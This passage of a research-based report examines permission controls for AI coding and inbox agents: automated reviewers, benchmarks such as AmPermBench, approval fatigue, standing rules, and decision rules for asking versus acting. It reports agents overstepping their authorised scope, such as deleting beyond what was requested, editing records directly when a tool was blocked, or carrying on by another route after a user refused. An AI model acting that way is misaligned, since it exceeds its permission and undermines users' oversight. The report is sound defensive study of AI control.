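The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine missed actions in only 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The tests also used an older reviewer model than the current default.

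In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, the reviewer accepted a statement such as "Clean up the PR" as permission for an action it didn't cover. Anthropic calls such statements "approval-shaped evidence". Similarly, a reviewer might take "Delete the newsletters from that shoe shop" as permission to delete everything from the shop, including a receipt the user needs for a return. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

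Under the current instructions, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't specify the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. The approval covers one action unless the user says it continues to apply.

Later tests suggest that auto mode is good at catching obvious dangers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own files.

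Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users mostly chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

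### AmPermBench and the missing scope

Automated review does much worse when the action looks routine and the doubt is about whether the user authorised it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) introduced AmPermBench, which tests this with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests involving cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting files from old experiments and deleting branches. Each request has a clear goal but unclear limits.

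Claude Code's agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the permitted scope. This was partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which never reached the reviewer. For instance, when the usual tool for deleting old experiment files was unavailable, agents often edited the project's records directly. But the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did check, and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the requests in their study were much more ambiguous than everyday ones.

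In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same requests. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of the authorised actions than of the out-of-scope ones.

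The reviewers failed partly because nobody had told them the rules. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke an unstated rule. In one task, for example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but neither the request nor the tools' output includes this limit.

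The researchers added one sentence to each request to specify which objects the agent could change, for example, only files belonging to a certain user and project. They then gave the reviewers the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
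| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model helped much less. It missed slightly more actions for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

The added sentence also changed what the agents did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a real user's often would not be. Still, the results support writing down a scope before the task begins, as in the London trip example. Auto mode may work against this because it encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, whose answers could supply the missing limits.

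Even with a clear scope, the reviewers made two kinds of error that a team can address. One came from missing information about the object. A request to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a reviewer needs the tools' output to identify the owner. In a separate test with ten model settings, reviewers given the scope missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without this output and 4% with it.

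Giving the reviewer all the tools' output would expose it to any instructions hidden there. It is safer for software to look up a few specific facts and pass on only those. Claude Code already does this before some commands that could discard unsaved work, by checking whether there is any and giving the reviewer the result. An inbox assistant could similarly give its reviewer each message's folder and sender address, but not the subject or text.

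The other error was to treat low risk as permission. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. A product that puts explicit permission first should ask the user about poorly authorised actions even when their effects seem small.

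Automated review can also be inconsistent, whereas a rule engine gives the same answer every time. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three runs and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

More structured review may reduce these errors. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents a reviewer that looks for evidence to justify each part of a tool call. It checks whether the tool suits the request, whether each detail comes from the request or from earlier results, and whether the request could reasonably mean something else. For example, if a user asks to "request $30 from Daniel" and the agent tries to send Daniel $30, the action fails the first check.

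On one benchmark, this method had an average error rate of 2.1% across 11 models on actions that didn't match the user's request, compared with 44.3% for simply asking a model to judge. On another benchmark, the rate fell only from 32.4% to 18.7%. The third check would be the most useful for the inbox assistant, because it would flag "clean up" as ambiguous before the agent archived unanswered messages.

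### Choosing a control

A sandbox limits what an action can reach, regardless of the model, the rules or the reviewer. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and websites a shell command can access. This is more reliable than a rule about the command's wording, because differently worded commands can often start the same program. But the sandbox doesn't cover a mail service connected through MCP. The closest equivalent there is to give the assistant account permissions that exclude deleting, if the service offers them.

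*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a system that combines a sandbox with review. The agent's commands run inside a container, a closed-off environment, and the software undoes any that the reviewer blocks. The reviewer can therefore consider what a command did as well as how it was written. This works for changes to files, but nobody can undo an email once it has left the container.

Most products need more than one of these controls. A team can start with deny rules for anything the agent must never do, then allow routine actions the user has explicitly permitted. It can use prompts for the few actions that are hard to reverse and automated review for the rest.

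| Control | Suits | Works poorly when | Use in the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Rare, costly actions that the user can judge from the prompt | Prompts are so frequent that she stops reading them | Show the messages the assistant wants to delete and ask |
| Standing rule | Actions that software can recognise from the tool or a simple detail | Permission depends on what a message says or why the agent is acting | Allow archiving and deny forwarding |
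| Automated review | Long tasks with many different actions and a stated scope | The scope is unclear, or one mistake would be severe | Check that the messages chosen for archiving are newsletters |
| Sandbox | Code and commands with effects that are hard to predict | The task has to change a real account | Try a new sorting program on a copy of the mailbox |

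## How people use permission prompts and standing rules

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it, and a standing rule helps only if it applies to the right cases. Android used to list an app's permissions when someone installed it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) examined whether users read and understood these lists, surveying 308 users and observing 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the list in each study, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant.

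Phones now mostly show a permission prompt when an app first needs something, such as the user's location. This is manageable for an app that needs only a few permissions, but an agent may need dozens of decisions from the user in one task.

### What a 93% approval rate can't show

When people see too many prompts, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

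These figures don't prove that users are inattentive, because most of the actions were probably fine. Suppose an agent shows 100 prompts, five of them for harmful actions. A careful user refuses those five and approves 95. Another user refuses five at random and also approves 95, but catches an average of only 0.25 harmful actions. In general,

approval rate = (1 − *b*) × *g* + *b* × *m*

where *b* is the share of prompts that concern harmful actions, *g* is the share of harmless actions the user approves, and *m* is the share of harmful ones she approves. Safety depends on *m*, which the approval rate alone can't reveal.

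Measuring *m* requires showing users actions already known to be harmful, as Anthropic did in its experiment with planted dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

People say they are more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, because people tend to overrate how careful they are.

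Some prompts don't give even an attentive reader enough information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

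Adding prompts can therefore make an assistant less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, without human participants. In an invented example, an agent performs 500 actions a day, five of them harmful. If it asks about only the ten that look riskiest, four of which are harmful, an alert user might catch three. A user exhausted by being asked about all 500 might catch one.

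### Yan's simulated day

Standing rules should help, because the user makes each decision once, before she is tired. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and evening planning. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

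One group of 34 approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 had automated review: a model had already allowed eight of the actions, and participants decided on the other ten. The remaining 35 wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox, ran automatically for this group.

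| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules took slightly less time than approving each action, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

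The rules gave little protection because most of them only triggered a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group (seven for each person), "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 produced prompts. Participants approved 133 of these, which accounted for most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

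They approved every type of overreach more often than the other groups did:

| Overreaching action | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rule set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
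| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants who chose "never" don't appear in the last column, which makes the rest look more permissive. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because 60% of the overreaching actions ran even when everyone in the standing-rules group is counted, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Yan's data can't show why. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that the important limits were already in place.

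Broad categories were part of the problem. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for, so "ask" was a sensible choice. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants, who couldn't know which requests would come up, still chose "ask".

### How much the experiment proves

Yan counts an action as overreach if the original task didn't call for it. But a user who approves a prompt has explicitly permitted that action and may welcome the suggestion. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport. The 133 approvals therefore show how easily an assistant can get permission for extra actions, but they don't measure how often people made a mistake.

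Before the day began, participants answered questions about whether an assistant should do such things, and comparing those answers with their later approvals gives a better sign of trouble. In 56 cases in the standing-rules group, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt for the matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Some may have changed their minds after seeing the details, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk.

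The automated reviewer in this experiment couldn't block anything. It correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. The result provides little evidence about systems such as Claude Code's auto mode, which block some actions themselves.

The groups also weren't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group. The gaps were larger in the original randomised sample (25.0 and 19.0 points), but that sample had only 16 people with standing rules. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a team can't judge its permission design by asking users whether they feel in control.

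Yan's participants kept nearly every decision for later, but programmers tend to make the opposite mistake and write standing rules that allow too much. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, for instance, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

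### Approving less and interrupting more

People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

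Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users have little need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

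The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Claude, which also classified the sessions, identified these common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
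| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 11% of the agent's stops were requests for approval, so a team that counts permission prompts will miss most of the times an agent consults its user. The figures don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

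Watching and interrupting works well for programming because people can test code and usually restore an earlier version. But an inbox assistant can send an email before its user has time to object, so it still needs approval for actions like that, or at least a delay before sending.

### Predicting what a user would share

An assistant can also reduce prompts by predicting a user's next decision from their past ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this for decisions about sharing personal data. They analysed answers from 203 of the 205 people they recruited in the US.

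Each participant imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about requests such as retrieving tax details. For each piece of data, they could always share it, share it once, refuse once or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need. When participants thought unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

These participants were more willing than Yan's to make decisions in advance, and 95.1% chose "always share" at least once. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the difference is that Wu and colleagues asked about a particular request, tool and piece of data. "Always give the calendar my meeting times" is easier to judge than "Always allow access to private information".

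Their prediction method combines collaborative filtering with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Collaborative filtering, a technique common in recommendation systems, predicts a user's decisions from those of people who made similar choices. The language model receives the confident predictions from this step, along with the user's own past decisions, age range, education, gender, and answers about AI and privacy. It then predicts whether the user would allow the request and gives a confidence score.

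Wu and colleagues tested the method on 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions from 181 participants, using questions that were not in the training data. It was correct 85.1% of the time. When they accepted only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered 25.9% of requests, and the user would have to decide the rest.

Participants had allowed sharing in 69% of these decisions, so always answering "allow" would have been right that often. The method scored 66.9% with none of the user's past decisions and 77.7% with her decisions on one to four requests. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) also found that a profile is a poor substitute for past choices. It gave nine models descriptions of 1,000 real people, including some from Wu's study, and asked the models to predict each person's answers to questions about sharing data. The best model matched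 40.4% of the answers, most of which were on four- or five-point scales.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the method erred by sharing too much or too little. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that participants had said never to share, and withheld 14.8% of what they had said always to share. It was usually too cautious with payment details, refusing 87.5% of the sharing that people had allowed, and too permissive with social apps, granting 23.3% of what they had refused. It was right every time for 12.7% of users, but only 49% of the time for one person whose choices varied widely between areas of life.

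These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a real product, because Wu and colleagues left one-time decisions out of the test, and these made up more than half of the participants' answers. They therefore tested the method only on cases in which people had been sure enough to choose a permanent answer.

### Whether a prediction counts as permission

A prediction based on explicit choices is still an inference. If a user let the inbox assistant share her travel dates with an airline and a hotel, a prediction that she would also share them with a car hire company may be right. But she hasn't given that permission, so the assistant should still ask.

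A user can explicitly permit an assistant to act on its predictions of her choices by telling it, "Decide these things the way I usually do," as people do with human assistants. This permission covers only the kinds of decision she had in mind. Permission to choose travel dates, for example, doesn't extend to choices about her passport number. She also needs to know roughly how often the predictions are wrong, and to be able to see and reverse them.

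Users' past choices may not be reliable evidence of their preferences either. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue or time pressure instead. Where users accept 97% of prompts, software can predict their decisions with 97% accuracy by approving everything, but it would reproduce their inattentive approvals along with those that reflect their preferences.

An assistant can still use predictions without treating them as permission. It can refuse a request that the user would probably refuse, as long as it tells her, because refusing only narrows what the assistant may do. It can also turn a pattern into a proposed rule: "You've approved sending your travel dates to this hotel four times. Always allow this?" Yan suggests this approach but would still require approval for messages to new recipients. Once the user agrees, the rule is explicit, and she can find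 it in her settings and withdraw it.

### Designing prompts and rules

A team can start by combining several approvals into one. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more harmful actions, since a rejected plan may just need a small change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists reviewing plans before they run among the alternatives to approving every action. The inbox assistant could show one plan for archiving 200 messages, then ask separately about the three it would delete.

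Prompts should describe consequences in plain words. "Permanently delete 3 messages from your airline, including a booking for Friday" is much easier to judge than the name of a tool and three ID numbers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the important fact is sometimes outside the action itself. Deleting a message may be harmless unless the agent has already deleted the only other copy, in which case the prompt has to mention the earlier deletion.

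Plain descriptions aren't enough, however. All of Yan's participants saw them and still approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. A prompt could also show how the action relates to the request, for example with the label "You didn't ask for this." Yan didn't test such a label, but it would give users the one fact that defined overreach in the experiment.

Rules expressed as consequences also need software that can identify which tools have those consequences. Yan built a version that uses a model to sort tools by consequence, based on their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have. A team should therefore check the sorting by hand for tools that can spend, send or delete.

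When a user writes a rule, the interface can show her what effect it would have: "With this setting, I would have asked you 14 times last week." Narrower options, such as allowing purchases under $40 for trips she has requested, would give her more choices than "allow" and "never". When she refuses a request, she should be able to say whether she is rejecting one action or the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a programmer who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits.

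For actions that the user has permitted and can reverse, the assistant can act by default and make undoing easy. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This approach suits archiving newsletters, but not reading private messages, which the assistant can't unread, or doing anything outside the permitted scope. Prompts should show whether and how the user can undo the action, as Salerno and colleagues recommend.

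A team can check whether people still read the prompts by planting test actions, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends as a way to detect declining judgement. The software occasionally replaces a real prompt with one for an action the user should clearly refuse, such as forwarding her tax return to a stranger. The software must not carry out the action, even if she approves it. The team should tell users in advance that such tests occur and explain each one immediately afterwards.

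If users refuse three of 20 planted actions, the measured refusal rate is 15%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so the team needs to combine results from many people. It should also record how often users refuse ordinary actions, since someone who refuses everything would pass every test. Comparing refusal rates for planted actions early and late in a session would show whether attention falls as prompts accumulate. If it does, the team should reduce the number of prompts before making them more alarming.

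## Deciding whether to ask, assume or act

Clarifying questions use up a user's limited attention, just as permission prompts do. If an assistant told to "clean up my inbox before my trip" asked about newsletters, receipts, calendar invitations and every unanswered message, the user would finish sooner by doing the job herself. The assistant can also handle gaps in her request without asking.

| Option | What it costs her | Example in the inbox |
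|---|---|---|
| Look for the answer | None of her time | Check her calendar for the dates of the trip |
| Ask | An interruption, and a wait until she replies | "Should I archive old messages you haven't answered?" |
| Proceed on a stated assumption | A moment to read it | "I'm treating shop offers as newsletters. Tell me if that's wrong." |
| Take a reversible step | Undoing it, if the guess was wrong | Archive a doubtful newsletter and show a button to restore it |
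| Proceed silently | The full cost of a mistake she may not notice | Archive a newsletter she told it to archive last month |
| Decline to act | The work stays undone | Leave an encrypted message where it is and tell her |

A stated assumption is a guess about the user's meaning that the assistant announces while it proceeds. It takes less effort for the user than a question because they have to reply only if the guess is wrong. But it protects them only if they read it while they can still change the result. For example, "I assumed you didn't need these receipts" doesn't help the user after the assistant has permanently deleted them.

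### When OpenAI wants a question

In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to look for missing information in the context or in trusted outside sources first, and to ask the user only if they are still unsure. They should then weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, a model should usually attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result. It can also ask a question while starting preliminary work.

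OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste the user's time and stating an assumption may be more helpful. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. OpenAI considers it a violation if the model only asks whether they meant New York or Minnesota.

It treats "Who's on the roster of the giants?" differently. The name could refer to a baseball team in San Francisco, an American football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan, so the model should ask. If its memory shows that the user follows the San Francisco team, it can answer straight away. Giving the San Francisco roster without such evidence is a violation. OpenAI doesn't explain why Rochester and the Giants differ, but the likely reason is that one Rochester is a much safer guess than any one of the three teams.

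Sometimes only the user knows the answer. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, OpenAI wants the model to ask about the tone and any special memories, because a generic card wouldn't help her much. This example is debatable, because a short draft followed by the same questions would give her something to react to and would fit OpenAI's own advice to combine asking with acting.

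In another example, a developer asks the model to translate Python code into JavaScript and reply only with valid code. The developer doesn't specify where the code will run, and asking would break the required format. The model therefore assumes it will run on Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, and states this in a comment at the top of the code.

When a question would let the assistant help, asking it is usually better than declining. If a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, OpenAI says the model should ask for the name of the medicine rather than reply "I can't answer that" or guess that it looks like ibuprofen.

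All of this advice is guideline-level, meaning that context can override it. OpenAI's release notes for the two later versions of the Spec list no changes to this advice.

### Weighing a wrong guess against an interruption

OpenAI gives no formula for the comparison, but a simple one follows from decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, *L* the loss to the user if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking her, in the same units as *L*. If the assistant acts on its guess, it loses nothing with probability *p* and *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, and her answer settles the matter, the loss is *c*. It should therefore ask when

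(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose the inbox assistant is 80% sure that a group of old emails from shops is clutter, and that the user has allowed it to delete as well as archive. Answering a question takes her 1.5 minutes, including the time to get back to what she was doing. If the assistant wrongly archives the emails, she needs 2 minutes to find and restore them. If it wrongly deletes them, she needs 120 minutes to get a copy of a receipt that was in one of them from the shop.

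| Action | Chance the guess is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.2 | 2 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Proceed |
| Delete | 0.2 | 120 minutes | 24 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Ask |

The assistant is equally sure in both rows, so it can't decide what to do from its confidence alone. Rearranging the rule gives the minimum confidence for acting, 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 25% for archiving and 98.75% for deleting. Many systems use a single cut-off for everything, such as 90%. An assistant with that cut-off would interrupt her to ask about archiving at 80% confidence, but delete her receipts without asking at 91%.

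*Act or Clarify?* (2026) models how people decide whether to ask for clarification and derives the same interaction, in which uncertainty should matter most when mistakes are serious. In the model, a rational person decides whether to ask based on her expected regret, which is how much worse she can expect to do than if she knew everything.

*L* has to cover the whole decision. If the same guess applies to 40 emails and the user would have to restore each one separately, a mistake would take 80 minutes to fix. The expected loss is then 16 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If one button restores all 40, the loss drops back to about 2 minutes and the assistant can proceed.

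### Horvitz's two thresholds

This way of deciding goes back to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, an email assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment for her to check.

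For each option, Horvitz calculates an expected utility by averaging over the case where the user wants the service and the case where she doesn't. For acting, this is

EU(act) = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

where *p* is now the probability that she wants the service and *u* is the value of each outcome. Asking and doing nothing have equations of the same form, and the system picks the option with the highest result.

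Suppose the user loses 50 seconds to an unwanted appointment window and 40 seconds to doing without help she wanted, and a question takes 10 seconds whether or not she wants help. If *p* is the probability that she wants help, doing nothing loses her an expected 40*p* seconds, which is less than 10 when *p* is under 25%. Acting loses her an expected 50(1 − *p*) seconds, which is less than 10 when *p* is over 80%. So the assistant should do nothing below 25%, ask between 25% and 80%, and act above 80%.

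The lower threshold is easy to forget. An assistant that only chooses between asking and acting will ask about services that hardly anyone wants.

Both thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action is more harmful when the user is concentrating on other work, and missing help is more harmful when she is in a hurry. Horvitz let users set the values or the thresholds themselves, which is still unusual. LookOut could also do part of a task when it lacked the information to finish. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz describes the system and some data on how long users read a message before they want help, but he doesn't test whether these thresholds helped people get more done.

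### Answers that may not help

The simple rule assumes that the user's reply removes all doubt, but she may reply "whatever you think" or answer a slightly different question. If only a fraction *h* of replies settle the matter, the benefit of asking shrinks to *h*(1 − *p*)*L*, while the time lost by asking stays the same. With *h* at one half, asking before the deletion is still worth 12 minutes. But for a mistake that would waste 10 minutes, the benefit falls from 2 minutes to 1, and asking is no longer worthwhile.

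The reply can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on telling real changes of preference from false memories that an attacker has planted, works out this case. An assistant that asks and then follows the reply pays for the question and still risks the reply's error rate, *e*. In the terms used here, asking beats guessing when

(1 − *p* − *e*)*L* > *c*

If the user is wrong 5% of the time about where her receipts are, asking before the deletion saves 0.15 × 120 = 18 minutes instead of 24. Once the assistant is more than 95% sure, always following her reply would make mistakes more likely. An assistant that combines her reply with its own evidence does at least as well as one that relies on either alone. This applies to questions of fact, such as which email contains the receipt. When the question is what the user prefers, her answer largely defines what is right.

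Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general rule that covers these cases and any number of possible actions. Let *V* be the expected value of the best action the assistant could take, given what it believes. The value of question *q* is

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) × *V*(after answer *y*) − *V*(now)

where the sum runs over every possible answer *y*. The assistant should ask if VoI(*q*) is greater than *c*. A question has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds its tests on this idea, using tasks in which a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

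The general rule can also change the decision about the shop emails, because it compares asking with the best available action, which may not be the one the user probably wants. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she wants the emails deleted and a 20% chance that she wants them left in the inbox. If she wants them deleted, she spends one minute deleting them later if the assistant archives them, and three minutes if it leaves them alone.

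| Option | Loss if she wants them deleted (80%) | Loss if she wants them kept (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 120 | 24 minutes |
| Leave alone | 3 | 0 | 2.4 minutes |
| Ask, then do what she says | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 minutes |
| Archive | 1 | 2 | 1.2 minutes |

Archiving now is slightly better than asking, which supports taking a reversible step. But if the user is running out of storage space, archiving doesn't help her and becomes the worse choice, so the assistant should ask.

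### The rule as an algorithm

Dong and colleagues turned the general rule into a procedure that a language model can follow without extra training:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. The software works out the expected value of each available action and notes the best.
3. The model proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how likely each answer is, and re-estimates what the user wants as if she had given that answer. The software then finds the best action in each case.
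5. The software averages these values over the possible answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking.
6. If the best question has a positive result, the assistant asks it, updates its estimates with the real answer and returns to step 2. If no question does, or it has used up its allowance of questions, it acts.

Researchers tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand for each task. The clearest gain came from a test that mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. The procedure scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold, which couldn't suit both stakes.

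The researchers set the value of each outcome and the penalty for each question before the test, but a real assistant doesn't have these numbers. The procedure also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another. And if the user wants something that isn't among the listed possibilities, the procedure gives no question credit for revealing it. A practical remedy is to add "something else" to both the list of possibilities and the possible answers.

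*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent samples several questions and several actions. The agent asks only if the best question, after subtracting a penalty for asking, is worth more than the best action.

### Estimating the doubt

All these rules need an estimate of *p*. One way to get it is to ask the model several times what a request requires and group the replies by meaning. If eight of ten replies about "clean up my inbox" amount to archiving newsletters, the software can use 0.8 as a rough value of *p*. A related method is to write several clarified versions of the request and compare the results. If the results differ between versions, the request is ambiguous. If they differ even when the same version is repeated, the model is unsure for some other reason, and asking the user may not help.

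Agreement between samples is weak evidence that a reading is correct, because a model that consistently misreads a request will give the same wrong reading each time. Repeated sampling also multiplies the computation needed at every step, which can make it too slow for a long task.

For code, a system can decide whether to ask by comparing what programs do. *CONTRA* (2026) keeps only the questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. In its tests with four models, this worked better than letting the model decide whether to ask, an approach that often missed necessary questions.

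Another method measures how much a question would narrow down the possibilities. The question's expected information gain is the uncertainty about the user's goal before asking, minus the average uncertainty after the answer, usually measured in bits. If a request has four equally likely readings, a yes-or-no question that splits them two and two gains 1 bit, while one that splits them one and three gains 0.81 bits. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions, using an estimate of this gain as the reward. Across five agents, its questions raised average success on customer-service tasks from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task.

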